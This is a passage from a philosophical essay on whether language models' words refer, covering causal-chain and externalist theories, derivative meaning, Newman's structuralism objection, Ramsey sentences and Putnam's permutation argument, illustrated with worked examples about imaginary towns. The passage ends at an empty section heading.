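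In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever had already applied externalism, the view that facts outside a speaker's mind help determine reference, to AI. They argue that existing theories are too closely tied to human psychology. They propose instead, much as Evans did, that a system can denote whatever is the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training, and that it needs no intention to do so. Patrick Butlin's view, also from 2021, is more restrictive. Mandelkern and Linzen summarise it as the view that externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for language models as such.

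Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, stays closer to Kripke. He assumes that models have no mental states and argues that many of their words refer anyway, including proper names and what he calls paradigm terms. He developed the argument further in a reply to a critic, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* On his reading of Kripke, people need an intention to keep a name's reference only when they first learn the name. After that, they only need to have no conflicting intention. The original intention is there to ensure continuity, because people are free to give the name to something else, such as an aardvark. A model lacks this freedom. Its makers designed it to continue the uses in its training text, so its design ensures continuity as the intention does for people.

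This is an attractive way to meet Kripke's condition, but models are more flexible than it suggests. If a user writes that her aardvark is called Napoleon and asks for a poem about him, a model will write about the aardvark. The design therefore does not tie the name to the emperor. Koch could answer that the model is now continuing the user's practice, as a person would. But he then needs to explain what determines which practice the model continues when several are available. In the human case, the speaker's intention determined this.

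In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), Mitchell Green objects that Koch's argument is needlessly controversial. He doubts that models use words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from, since they build vectors from statistics and cannot see a red beach ball. Koch replies that he meant only that the models' makers built them to continue people's uses of words, by whatever mechanism. He adds that people can refer by name to things they cannot perceive, which is the main lesson of the causal theory.

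Green prefers to start from the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, the act of uttering words as words of a language. Someone who knows a little Swahili grammar can utter a Swahili sentence without knowing what it means, and its words keep their usual meaning. Green argues that models can do this too because they are sensitive to grammar. Koch answers that a phatic act also requires an intention. A person whose cough happens to sound like "go" has not said the word. But if design can replace the intention that Kripke required, it is hard to see why it could not replace this one too, so Green could use Koch's argument.

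In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* (2025), Samuel Wheeler denies that a model's uses of names belong to human chains of communication. He says its outputs can still have meaning and be true or false, which he attributes in his subtitle to "design intention and derivative reference".

### Libraries and photocopiers

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask how much one can explain without attributing beliefs, desires or intentions to language models. They examine a view they call bibliotechnism, that a model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written.

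They distinguish basic meaning, which words have when an agent produces them directly, from derivative meaning, which copies have. Suppose a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. The name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, although nobody intended anything by making the copy. It refers to him because it has the right causal connection to the name the biographer wrote.

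Language models write sentences that nobody has written before, which is an obvious difficulty for this view. Lederman and Mahowald address it by considering simpler programs. One copies single words at random from human texts. Each word keeps its reference, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they think the sentence as a whole means nothing, because only chance put the words together. Another program replaces the name in a human-written sentence with a different name. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. Because this program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence, the new sentence can inherit its meaning from both its words and that structure.

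Language models do something more complicated, and Lederman and Mahowald propose that the feature a model has to preserve is intelligibility. A string of words is intelligible if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of the language. Being grammatical is not enough, since a grammatical sentence can be nonsense. A rough test is whether the intelligibility of the output would change with that of the input. A model trained on intelligible text mostly produces intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. They conclude that a model's new sentences can have derivative meaning even when the sentences are false.

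This account explains why the word "Peano" in a chatbot's answer would refer to Peano, and it avoids the question of whether models can intend anything. It also gives the model the modest role of passing on reference that human writers established.

### Names that a model coins

A name that a model invents has no earlier uses to inherit its reference from. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, give them an unrelated new name and state true facts about them without revealing who they were. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet criticising the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction, the revolt that ended the Terror. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. If GPT-4 followed the instructions, no text it learned from had used the name for him.

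In the second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes the picture using those names. Suppose it draws a castle and calls the left tower "Brill". The tower did not exist until the model drew it, so no human writer could have named it.

If bibliotechnism is true and these names refer, they must still get their reference from someone's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possible sources and object to each.

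| People whose intentions might fix the reference | Objection |
| --- | --- |
| Raters who gave feedback in training | Models without feedback training can probably do the task well enough too |
| The model's makers | If one team built a model to measure the probability of sentences and another built the same model as a chatbot, only the second model's names would refer |
| The user who wrote the prompt | The same prompt could come from a program that generates text at random |
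| Readers of the output | Readers can also find a sentence in marks that the wind has made in the sand |

The objection about makers also threatens Wheeler's view if designers' intentions have to explain reference in every model. The objection about users seems weaker, because in practice people who ask for the name intend it to stand for whoever the text describes, and that could be enough to give it a reference. A random prompt that happens to contain the same request is so unusual that our judgment about it may be unreliable, and someone could accept that the name refers to nobody in this case.

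Cappelen and Dever have a more sophisticated version of the appeal to readers, in which the right interpretation is the one that gives the interpreter the most knowledge. This would exclude marks made by the wind, because they are too random for anyone to learn from. Lederman and Mahowald reply with the example of a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, making a sound like the English word "rain". A listener could learn about the weather from the croak, but the frog has not used an English word.

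The new name might instead get its reference from the description, since words like "French", "monarchy" and "Committee of Public Safety" all have human histories. The name would then refer to whoever fits the description. This works well for the tower, because "the left tower" picks out one thing in the picture, but less well for Marion Starlight, because much of the description also fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who served on the Committee and was executed with Robespierre. A person playing this game would have decided on someone before starting, and that decision would settle who the name referred to. The model may not have decided on anyone. One could test this by stopping the game at the same point many times and asking for the answer. If the model sometimes said Robespierre and sometimes Saint-Just, the name probably had no definite reference before the model answered.

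Lederman and Mahowald point out that the problem disappears if models have intentions, because a model can then introduce a name as a person does. They connect this with interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation is accurate, applies to many situations and is easy to use. For example, if someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the easiest way to predict what it will say about Lu is to suppose that it believes this. The view does not require the model to be conscious.

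Lederman and Mahowald regard the names that models coin as some evidence that models have attitudes of this kind. The evidence is limited because it depends on the judgment that those names refer. Someone confident that models intend nothing can reject that judgment and still accept that a model's ordinary words have derivative meaning. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this option. It would mean that only the words a model inherits refer, as one would expect if reference comes from the chain.

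### What history leaves undecided

Gary Ostertag doubts that history alone can determine even the reference of ordinary words. In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), a reply to Mandelkern and Linzen in the journal *Computational Linguistics*, he calls the view that history alone is enough "naïve externalism". He notes that Mandelkern and Linzen do not explicitly endorse this view, but he thinks their optimism depends on it.

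He argues that when people ask why something is so, they usually want to know why it is so rather than something else, and that a good answer has to cite a difference between the two. Suppose John has paresis, a disease that develops only in some people with untreated syphilis, and his friends do not. John's untreated syphilis helps explain why he became ill and they did not, but only if his friends did not have it too.

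The history of the word "water" explains why it refers to H2O rather than XYZ, because only H2O was present when people on Earth used the word. But it does not explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than oxygen. Every sample of water that anyone has named contains oxygen, so the history of the word leads back to both. Deference to chemists does not obviously help, because oxygen is also present whenever chemists use the word in the presence of water. They do not call pure oxygen water, but they call many impure samples water, and what they count as water varies with the experiment. Ostertag concludes that we would have to explain how ordinary speakers defer to the right class of expert uses, which is difficult without mentioning anyone's beliefs or abilities.

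This is a problem for a theory that explains reference by causes alone, but it arises at the beginning of the chain, where people first connect the word with the liquid. Those people had thirst, purposes and beliefs, and presumably some of these made the word refer to the liquid rather than to one of its elements. A model would only have to take over the word with the reference people had already given it, much as Luke takes over the name "Peano" without having met the man.

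Ostertag's other objection concerns this step. He points out that Kripke explained how a name is passed on by appealing to the receiver's intention rather than to causes alone. He accepts that models' outputs could in principle refer if models could have such intentions, or if deference turned out to be unnecessary, but he doubts that either is the case.

### Whether the receiver must intend anything

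In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that models cannot have the necessary intentions. They begin with ambiguous words. In their example, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else assumes she means a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would call her statement false. If so, her intention determines what she said, even though her listeners' interpretation is more natural.

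They argue that the same holds for all words, because any set of sounds or marks could have belonged to many languages. "Boot" can mean footwear or the storage space of a car, depending on which English someone is speaking. To use a word with its conventional meaning, a speaker has to connect with one set of conventions rather than another.

Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated the objection that reference requires intentions. They reject the strong version, that a speaker must intend a word to refer to whatever fits the speaker's beliefs, because Luke's case shows it is wrong. They find it more plausible that a speaker only has to intend, perhaps without ever thinking about it, to use words as the community does. They leave open whether models can do this, and warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

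Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the intentions can be implicit, but they deny that deference can replace them. When Luke learns the name "Peano", he acquires a concept that he can combine with others and that explains his later uses of the name. If he also named his aardvark Peano, he would need a second concept. They think a model has nothing comparable, for several reasons. Its tokens are often not meaningful units. The same architecture could process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in it marks its data as language. Training rewards only the prediction of tokens, and chance affects which token the model produces.

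They also say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word means the animal or the sports equipment. This is true of the token's initial vector, but later vectors depend on context. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a study of BERT, an earlier language model, in which the vectors for an ambiguous word formed a separate cluster for each sense. In an objection to Cappelen and Dever, Hattiangadi and Schoubye suggest that if a famous boxer is the dominant source of a model's vector for "Muhammad", the model will refer to the boxer when it tells another Muhammad his credit score. The same reply applies, since a model that represents the name differently in the two contexts need not make this mistake. But separate clusters do not show that one of them is about an animal, and whether a word's reference passes to states inside the model is a separate question.

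In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea replies to a similar argument from how models work that a description of neurons firing includes no intentions either, yet people have them. This shows only that a description of a model's parts cannot settle whether it has intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue against Lederman and Mahowald by imagining English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If people had written the training text in English*, with the same marks in the same order, the model would have learned the same weights and produced the same outputs. They conclude that models respond to statistical patterns and not to whether the text is intelligible.

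This argument seems to prove too much. A photocopier would also produce the same marks from a page of English*, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies normally preserve the meaning of the original. A process can therefore pass on meaning without being sensitive to what the words mean. They could answer that a photocopier reproduces a sentence that somebody meant, while a model often produces one that nobody has meant. But then they would have to say that "Plato was born in 1564" is meaningless when it comes from the simple program that replaces names. That view is possible but not the obvious one, since the sentence contains a person's words in an arrangement that a person chose.

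Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why models' outputs seem meaningful. Readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote them and choose the interpretation most likely to teach them something. If a chatbot outputs "A bat is a mammal that can fly," readers take "bat" to mean the animal because the sentence would otherwise be obviously false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this ersatz meaning.

### Correction and deference

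People often show deference in how they respond to correction. Someone who calls a tree a beech will usually accept a forester's correction that it is an elm, because they already meant "beech" in the forester's sense. Chatbots trained on human feedback often respond similarly, apologising and changing the name of the tree when a user points out the mistake.

But deference requires more than accepting correction. A phone keyboard may stop changing an unusual surname after its owner has corrected it a few times, but it does not defer to the owner about what the name refers to. In Putnam's sense, a speaker also defers selectively, to people who know about trees and not to anyone who objects. A model that accepted every user's correction would abandon a correct use of "beech" as readily as a mistaken one, so accepting corrections would not make the word refer to beeches.

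Pretraining also involves a kind of correction, since every wrong prediction moves the model slightly closer to how people write. This supports Koch's claim that training keeps a model's uses of words continuous with earlier ones. But this correction favours common uses over expert ones, so a model would learn a widespread confusion of elms with beeches. Its word "beech" could still refer to beeches, because the writers' word would, but its use of the word would depend on the majority rather than on experts.

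A better sign of deference would be a stable tendency to follow the right sources. Suppose a botanist's description of a tree conflicts with a passer-by's confident claim about it. If a model given both followed the botanist, and likewise followed experts on minerals, diseases and legal terms, it would be treating its own use of words as answerable to experts. Most people do little more than this, and few could explain it.

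Hattiangadi and Schoubye would presumably object that such a tendency is not an intention. But they hold that implicit intentions consist of connections between internal representations and behaviour, which the speaker need not be able to put into words. A trained tendency that depended on the right internal states would seem to count as an implicit intention. They can deny this only by insisting that a model's states represent nothing except tokens. The chain of reference would then depend on what a model's internal states represent, although it had seemed to make those states unimportant.

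### Words without a bearer

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, a reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy accept the argument for only a narrow class of expressions, mainly proper names such as "Peano" and words for natural kinds such as "water". Most words are not like these. "Democracy", "love" and "mathematics" also have histories of use, but Baggio and Murphy think those histories lead back to concepts, which organise what people know, feel and do, rather than to an object that somebody could have named by pointing at it.

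Words such as "here", "now" and "us" raise another difficulty, because their reference depends on who uses them, when and where. A model can learn how people have used "here", but it does not inherit a location from them, so it is unclear what place the word could refer to in a chatbot's answer.

Koch extends his argument beyond names and natural kinds to other kind terms, including social ones. If human writers' word "democracy" already refers to a form of government, a language model can inherit that reference even though there is no object to point to. But this reply depends on a separate explanation of how human words for abstract things refer, because the chain can pass on only the reference those words already have.

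The restriction matters because names alone do not make a statement. "Peano taught in Bologna" also needs the word "taught." Baggio and Murphy have a practical reason to care about this, since people want to be able to say that a model's biography of Peano contains mistakes. If the model's words did not refer to anything, the mistakes would exist only in readers' interpretations, as on the ersatz view.

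But Baggio and Murphy also doubt that words connect directly with things in the world, even for people. On their view, it is people who refer to things, using concepts and intentions that models lack. They therefore suggest that a model's text can be about electrons although neither the model nor its words refer to them. The text has the subject matter it would have had if a person had written it, so readers can judge whether it is true without attributing a mind to the model. Their suggestion is close to what Lederman and Mahowald call derivative meaning, since the text is about electrons only because people already have a word for them.

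## Newman's objection: whether structure can single out what it is about

If shared structure is enough for reference, the arrangement of a model's vectors has to single out dogs or Warsaw by itself, which it does not have to do if the model's words refer because of their history. The mathematician Max Newman argued in 1928 that no arrangement can single out what it is about by itself. His target was Russell's claim that we can know only the structure of the unperceived world, but his argument applies to any theory on which structure alone determines what something is about.

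### A relation for every pattern

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, starts from the point that a collection of things has structure only with respect to a relation among them. A group of people has one structure with respect to who knows whom, and perhaps a different one with respect to who is taller than whom. Newman's theorem is that for any pattern, there is a relation that gives that pattern to any collection with the right number of members.

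To prove this, let D be the set of nodes in the pattern, R the relation among them, and X any collection with as many members as D. Some mapping f then pairs the members of D one to one with the members of X. We can define a relation R* on X so that R*(f(a), f(b)) holds exactly when R(a, b) does, which makes f an isomorphism by definition. In *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, Ketland gives a version in which X may also be larger than D, in which case the pattern fits a part of X.

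Suppose a model has vectors for "dog", "wolf" and "trout". We can match these words, in order, with three unrelated objects, the Eiffel Tower, a shoe and a teapot, and define the "quasi-distance" between any two objects as the distance between the vectors for their matching words.

| Pair of vectors | Distance | Pair of objects | Quasi-distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog–wolf | 0.2 | tower–shoe | 0.2 |
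| dog–trout | 0.7 | tower–teapot | 0.7 |
| wolf–trout | 0.8 | shoe–teapot | 0.8 |

The vectors are now second-order isomorphic to the objects. Each of the other five ways of matching vectors to objects would also give a second-order isomorphism, with its own quasi-distances. If a vector referred to whatever occupies its place in some isomorphic structure, the vector for "dog" would refer to the Eiffel Tower as much as to dogs.

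Newman anticipated the objection that quasi-distance is not a real relation, only a list of numbers made up for the occasion. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. His example has four things, called a, α, β and γ, and a relation that links only a with each of the others. Defined just as a list of pairs, this relation is fictitious. But "x and y have names from different alphabets" links exactly the same pairs, and it is a real relation, though a trivial one. Newman argued that a real relation can be found in a similar way for any number of things and any pattern, once the things have names.

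A defender of Russell therefore has to claim that the right relation is important, not just real. But on Russell's theory, we know only the pattern of relations among unperceived events, and the rival relations all have the same pattern, so Newman saw no way to compare their importance. He concluded that if we know only structure, we know only how many things there are. He thought this was plainly wrong, because finding out whether matter consists of atoms, for instance, takes evidence beyond a count of things.

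### Russell's concession

Russell replied to Newman in a letter of 24 April 1928, much of which appears in Demopoulos and Friedman's *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*. He agreed that his statements that we know only the structure of the physical world were "either false or trivial", and he was "somewhat ashamed" not to have noticed this himself. He added that he had not really meant them. He had always assumed that percepts and unperceived events can overlap in space and time, and that overlap is a relation people can perceive.

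This is close to the remedy Newman had proposed. If people directly understand what it is for two events to be near each other, then the claim that unperceived events have a certain structure with respect to nearness could be false, so it is no longer trivial. But Newman warned that once Russell allows direct knowledge of one relation among unperceived things, he needs a reason not to allow more. Demopoulos and Friedman add that Russell never explained how, on his theory of knowledge, people could know even one such relation.

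Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, doubts that Russell conceded anything important. In his letter to Newman, Russell remarks in brackets that a claim about the number of events is not quite so trivial if the number is finite. Landini thinks he meant "not finite". A well-ordering is a series in which every part has a first member. All well-orderings of a finite collection have the same pattern, but those of an infinite collection can differ, so an infinite number of events would not determine their order. Russell's construction of space assumed infinitely many events, so on this reading he thought his theory was already safe. But Landini admits that the typed letter, which Russell corrected by hand, shows no sign of a missing word. The remark also makes sense as it stands, since it would be informative to learn that the universe contains a particular number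 of events. Newman's theorem also holds for infinite collections, whatever Russell meant.

### Observations and enough things

According to *Is Structure Not Enough*, Newman's paper went almost unnoticed until Demopoulos and Friedman revived it in 1985. They applied its objection to Ramsey sentences, which replace a theory's words for unobserved properties with variables. In the radium example, a variable replaces "contains radium". The resulting sentence is true if some property belongs to every plate-fogging rock and only to rocks that make a Geiger counter click. That property could be containing radium, but it could also be fogging a plate, so the sentence is true as long as every plate-fogging rock makes a counter click. Someone could accept that without believing in anything unobserved.

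Demopoulos and Friedman argue that the same holds for physics in general. If a theory is consistent and everything it implies about observable things is true, then its Ramsey sentence is true as a matter of logic, provided there are the right number of things. Ketland proves a more careful version, which uses the idea of a model in the logician's sense, a possible arrangement of things in which every sentence of the theory is true. The Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that meets two conditions:

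1. Its observable part is isomorphic to the observable part of the real world.
2. Its unobservable part has as many members as there really are unobservable things.

The proof of the harder direction uses Newman's argument again, carrying the relations among unobservable things in the model across to the real unobservable things. Ketland's version also corrects the small mistake of assuming that true observable consequences are enough. A theory can have only true observable consequences even though none of its models fits the observable world. His example comes from arithmetic, and he thinks a real case would presumably depend on whether there are infinitely many observable things.

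Ketland also gives an example about time. A realist might claim that moments, ordered by "before", form a continuous line like the real numbers. The Ramsey sentence states only that there are some things and some relation that orders them like the real numbers. That is true if there are enough things of any kind, so it is no longer a claim about time. In a blog post, *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), Ketland concludes that this form of structural realism is more or less equivalent to constructive empiricism. Constructive empiricism is Bas van Fraassen's view that accepting a theory requires believing only what it implies about observable things, which is less than structural realists had hoped to believe.

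The argument also applies to language models, though none of these philosophers was writing about them. If a text-trained model observes only strings of text, then by Ketland's theorem the Ramsey sentence of everything the model has learned is true exactly when what the sentence implies about the text is correct and enough objects exist.

Physics also has relations that connect observable things with unobservable ones, and Ketland replaces the words for these with variables too. For text, one such relation is naming, which connects a word with the thing it names. If naming is only a variable, the result is worse for reference, because the structure leaves open both what "dog" names and what it is for a word to name something. Any pairing of words with things could count as naming, as long as the other relations changed to suit it.

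Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, replies that the charge of triviality ignores the central role of observation in science. He is right that a Ramsey sentence can be false, because the observations it predicts may not occur. For a text-trained model, though, only predictions about text can fail. *Ramsey sentences, structural realism and trivial realization* replies that defensible versions of structural realism need not accept the premises that make the position collapse. The obvious premise to reject is that any list of pairs counts as a relation. The replies on behalf of language models all try something similar.

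### Which side is fixed

Søgaard replies to Newman that the measure of distance in a model's vector space is fixed. Researchers usually use cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, and nobody can adjust it afterwards to improve the match. Søgaard is right about this, but it fixes only the distances between vectors. Those distances were already fixed in the teapot example, while the quasi-distance between the objects could still vary because cosine distance doesn't restrict it.

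He also points out that a model's match with the world is at best a homomorphism, not an isomorphism. This seems to weaken his position. Every isomorphism is a homomorphism, so every match Newman can construct still counts. A homomorphism can also map several things to one, which allows further matches with collections that do not have the right number of members.

His third point is more promising. He defines a world model as a graph whose relations are at least partly interpretable, for example as distance in space or as one category belonging to another. A researcher who claims that distances between vectors correspond to distances in kilometres has specified a relation in the world, and measurement could prove the claim wrong. But then it is the researcher's interpretation that connects the vectors with the world. Interpretability is also not enough by itself, since a relation like "has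 a name from a different alphabet" is easy to interpret too.

Li and colleagues reply more directly in their study of language models and brain scans. They accept that claiming only that some relation among brain responses matches the model would be trivial. They claim that two specific relations match, namely which vectors are nearest neighbours in the model and which responses are nearest neighbours in the brain recordings. They regard these as the same relation, and so as an instance of Newman's own remedy.

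This answers the charge of triviality, since the experiment could have failed. But the relation is the same on both sides only because both sides consist of lists of numbers. Dogs and wolves are not lists of numbers, and they have no nearest neighbours until someone decides whether to compare them by size, ancestry or diet. Newman's remedy also requires someone who understands what the relation is when it holds among unperceived things. In this experiment the researchers fill that role, not the model.

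A defender could say that people are no better off. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that a general form of the objection threatens every causal theory of perception. Newman thought that people first learn what nearness is from pairs of percepts and then have to extend the idea to things as remote from experience as the inside of an atom. A model could similarly start from nearness in text, but the extension would be much harder, because the nearness of two lamps in a person's visual field is at least spatial, like the nearness of the lamps themselves, while two words can be near each other in a sentence about things on different continents.

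### Success on new pairs

Held-out tests provide better evidence that a match is not contrived. In Li and colleagues' best cases, the right word was among the nearest 20 or 30 for slightly over 40% of held-out words, compared with about 2% expected by chance for the nearest 30.

Quasi-distances could not pass a test like this. Suppose someone adds the word "salmon" to the earlier example and matches it with a bicycle. The vector for "salmon" is probably close to the one for "trout", which was matched with the teapot. But nothing about the bicycle and the teapot determines the quasi-distance between them. It has no value until someone copies over the distance between the two vectors, so that distance can't be used to predict it.

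Success on new pairs therefore shows that researchers have found a relation that exists independently of their matching. But to find it they used the known pairs as anchors, which are items whose match is fixed by something other than structure.

### Counting the matchings

Once someone has fixed the relation in the world, structure can rule out many ways of matching the pattern's elements to things in the world. How many matchings remain depends on how regular the pattern is.

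| Things to match | Possible matchings | Survivors if any relation will do | Survivors if the relation is fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four towns on a road | 24 | 24 | 1, by road distance |
| Six evenly spaced hues | 720 | 720 | 12, by distance around the colour circle |

For the four towns, the rank order of the distances is enough to identify each town. Suppose four unlabelled points can be matched to the towns so that their six distances are in the same order. Only one matching does this. The two points furthest apart must be Arden and Dorn. The next longest distance is the 60 km from Bray to Dorn, so the point that belongs to both pairs is Dorn. The other end of the longest distance is Arden, the other end of the next longest is Bray, and the remaining point is Colne.

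The hues are red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta, equally spaced around a circle. Red can go to any of the six places. Yellow must then go to one of the two places next to red, which fixes the other four. That gives 6 × 2 = 12 matchings, which correspond to turning the circle and flipping it over. All 12 preserve every distance exactly, so measuring the distances more precisely could not show which matching is right. One of them swaps every hue with its opposite, so the vector for "red" matches cyan.

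Another fixed relation can break such a symmetry. Suppose yellow is the lightest hue and blue, directly opposite, is the darkest. Two matchings remain, the correct one and one that exchanges red with green and magenta with cyan. Adding that green is lighter than red leaves only the correct one. The words "left" and "right" are similar, because much of what people write about one side would be equally true of the other. Facts that are true of only one side, such as which hand most people write with, help distinguish them.

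Irregularity therefore helps, but it does not guarantee the right answer if the model contains errors. The imagined model of the four towns had a few distances in the wrong order. Swapping the vectors for "Arden" and "Bray" makes the order perfect, so the wrong matching of vectors to towns fits better than the right one.

| Pair of towns | Road distance (km) | Distance with vectors matched by name | Distance with "Arden" and "Bray" exchanged |
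| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arden–Bray | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bray–Colne | 20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Arden–Colne | 30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Colne–Dorn | 40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Bray–Dorn | 60 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Arden–Dorn | 70 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

If the best structural match determined reference, the vector for "Arden" would refer to Bray, and the model would have no false beliefs about the order of the distances. It is more natural to say that the model has confused the two towns, but that requires the vector for "Arden" to refer to Arden for some reason other than its position in the structure. In a vocabulary of many thousands of words, exchanging two would usually disturb many other relations, so such errors should be less common. They seem most likely for pairs that people write about in nearly the same way, such as two small villages in the same valley.

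### Founded and natural relations

If nature itself distinguished the right relations, nobody would need to specify them. Rudolf Carnap tried a version of this idea in 1928, as Demopoulos and Friedman explain. He wanted to define every term in science by structure alone. The last undefined relation was remembered similarity between experiences, which he tried to define as the only relation with a certain structure. But he saw that shuffling which experiences occupy which places in the relation can produce a different relation with the same structure.

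Carnap's solution was to count only "founded" relations, those that correspond to something natural that people can experience. He suggested that being founded might be a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman think this is absurd, and they seem right, since logic applies equally to every relation. Li and colleagues credit Carnap with the idea that structural similarity can ground content if the system uses the relations. This is a loose reading, because Carnap's restriction to relations people can experience doesn't require a system to use them.

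The philosopher David Lewis defended a similar restriction on metaphysical grounds. He held that some properties and relations are more natural than others, as mass is more natural than being either a shoe or a Tuesday, and that a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits its use reasonably well. This is probably the best hope for someone who wants structure to determine almost entirely what it is about. On his view, the difference between natural and contrived relations exists whether or not anyone knows about it, so it could help fix what a text-trained model's words refer to as much as it does for a person's.

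Allowing only important relations helps very little with small structures. A shoe is about 10 cm high, a teapot about 15 cm and the Eiffel Tower about 330 m. If "dog" is matched with the teapot, "wolf" with the shoe and "trout" with the tower, the differences in height are in the same order as the distances between the vectors. Height is a real physical property that nobody invented for this purpose. For any three things with three unequal distances, one of the six matchings gets the order right, whatever the distances measure. Newman foresaw this difficulty, writing that even if someone could say which relations are important, they would still need evidence that important relations do not produce every possible structure.

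Larger structures are much harder to match by accident. Four things have six distances between them, which can be ranked in 720 orders, and the 24 possible matchings can produce at most 24 of those orders. Ten things have 45 distances and about 10⁵⁶ possible orders, but only about 3.6 million matchings. A single natural relation is therefore very unlikely to fit the whole pattern of a large vocabulary by chance. Chance matches are more likely in practice, because researchers accept approximate matches and can combine several relations with whatever weights fit best.

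A more serious limitation is that much of what people write concerns relations that are not especially natural in Lewis's sense, such as being more expensive than something or having been prime minister before someone. If only natural relations can single things out, a model's words for animals may be better at picking out what they refer to than its words for prices. Lewis allowed naturalness to come in degrees, so a defender could say that price is at least more natural than quasi-distance.

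Structural realists disagree about whether a restriction of this kind saves their view. Dewar (*Ramsey equivalence*, 2017) argues that the restriction would not help realists even if they were entitled to it, because the Ramsey sentence would still be an implausible account of a theory's structural content. Gogianu (*Carnap Sentences and the Newman Problem*) finds that a later method of Carnap's for adding non-structural constraints to a theory limits the objection but still does not single out individual objects.

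### Putnam's permutations

Hilary Putnam later reached a similar conclusion by starting with a language that people already speak and changing what its words refer to, whereas Newman had started with a pattern and found a relation to fit it. Suppose "Arden" now refers to Bray, "Bray" to Colne, "Colne" to Dorn and "Dorn" to Arden. Suppose also that "is further east than" now holds between two towns exactly when the ordinary relation holds between the towns their new names used to refer to. The sentence "Dorn is further east than Arden" is now about Arden and Bray, but it is still true. If we reinterpret every other word in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value.

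The key step is the same as in Newman's proof, a one-to-one mapping that carries the relations along. For text-trained models, this means that even a perfect collection of true sentences would not determine what its words refer to. But the argument applies to people's sentences too, so it cannot show that models lack something people have. If people's words do refer to particular things, something more than the truth of their sentences must determine which things those are.

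Landini attributes to Merrill the proposal that only physical properties and relations are eligible, which rules out most of Putnam's contrived interpretations. This is close to Lewis's view. Putnam replied that which relations are physical depends on which predicates the theory of physics adopts, and the reference of those predicates is also in question. Landini calls the result something of a stalemate. Putnam replied similarly to philosophers who said that causes fix reference. He argued that a theory of causes is just more sentences, and that the word "cause" can be reinterpreted like any other.

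Lewis and others answered that causes themselves connect words with things, whatever the word "cause" refers to. This seems right. When a traveller arrives in Arden and reads the name on a sign, the town is part of what causes her to use the name as she does, and reinterpreting her sentences cannot change that. A text-trained model has no such direct contact with the town, so any causal connection between its word and the town runs through people who have been there.

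## Whether resemblance carries over from one link to the next

Structure from the towns, like any causal influence from them, reaches a text-trained model only through people. Travellers' beliefs resemble the road to some degree, their writing resembles their beliefs, and the model resembles their writing. By the transitivity argument, the model therefore resembles the road. Whether this follows is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on how exact each resemblance is and which relation it preserves.

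### Exact matches and the relation in the middle

Exact matches compose however many links there are, and this holds for homomorphisms as well as isomorphisms.

The links have to preserve relations in the same direction, though. Suppose every statement in a text about which of two towns is further east is true, but the text leaves some of these facts out. Suppose also that a model reproduces every relation in the text, but training has given it some that the text doesn't contain. Every relation in the text then holds on the road and is present in the model. But the model may contain other relations that don't hold on the road, and lack some that do. Someone who examined only the model could not tell which of its relations hold on the road.

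Both links must also preserve the same relation in the text. Suppose a newspaper prints the correct distance between each pair of towns on the road from Arden to Dorn, but mentions Arden and Dorn together most often because their football teams are rivals. A model trained on the newspaper gives two towns closer vectors the more often they are mentioned together, so Arden and Dorn get the closest vectors even though they are the farthest apart on the road.

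| Pair of towns | Road distance, as printed (km) | Joint mentions | Distance in the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arden–Bray | 10 | 40 | 0.65 |
| Bray–Colne | 20 | 60 | 0.55 |
| Arden–Colne | 30 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Colne–Dorn | 40 | 30 | 0.70 |
| Bray–Dorn | 60 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Arden–Dorn | 70 | 90 | 0.50 |

The printed distances match the road exactly, and the order of the model's distances exactly matches the order of the joint mentions. Yet the rank correlation between the road and the model is −0.03. Nothing about distance has carried over, because the model matches the text in its joint mentions rather than in its printed distances.

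The argument has more support in real newspapers, where Louwerse and Zwaan could recover the layout of American cities from which ones were mentioned together. But that depends on how people write about cities, so each new subject has to be checked separately.

Looser kinds of resemblance have the same weakness. A tomato resembles a fire engine in colour and a fire engine resembles a furniture van in size, but a tomato is not much like a furniture van. *Generalization-based similarity* (2023) compares elements of algebraic structures by the general expressions that cover both, and proves that similarity in this sense is symmetric but not always transitive.

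### Errors that add

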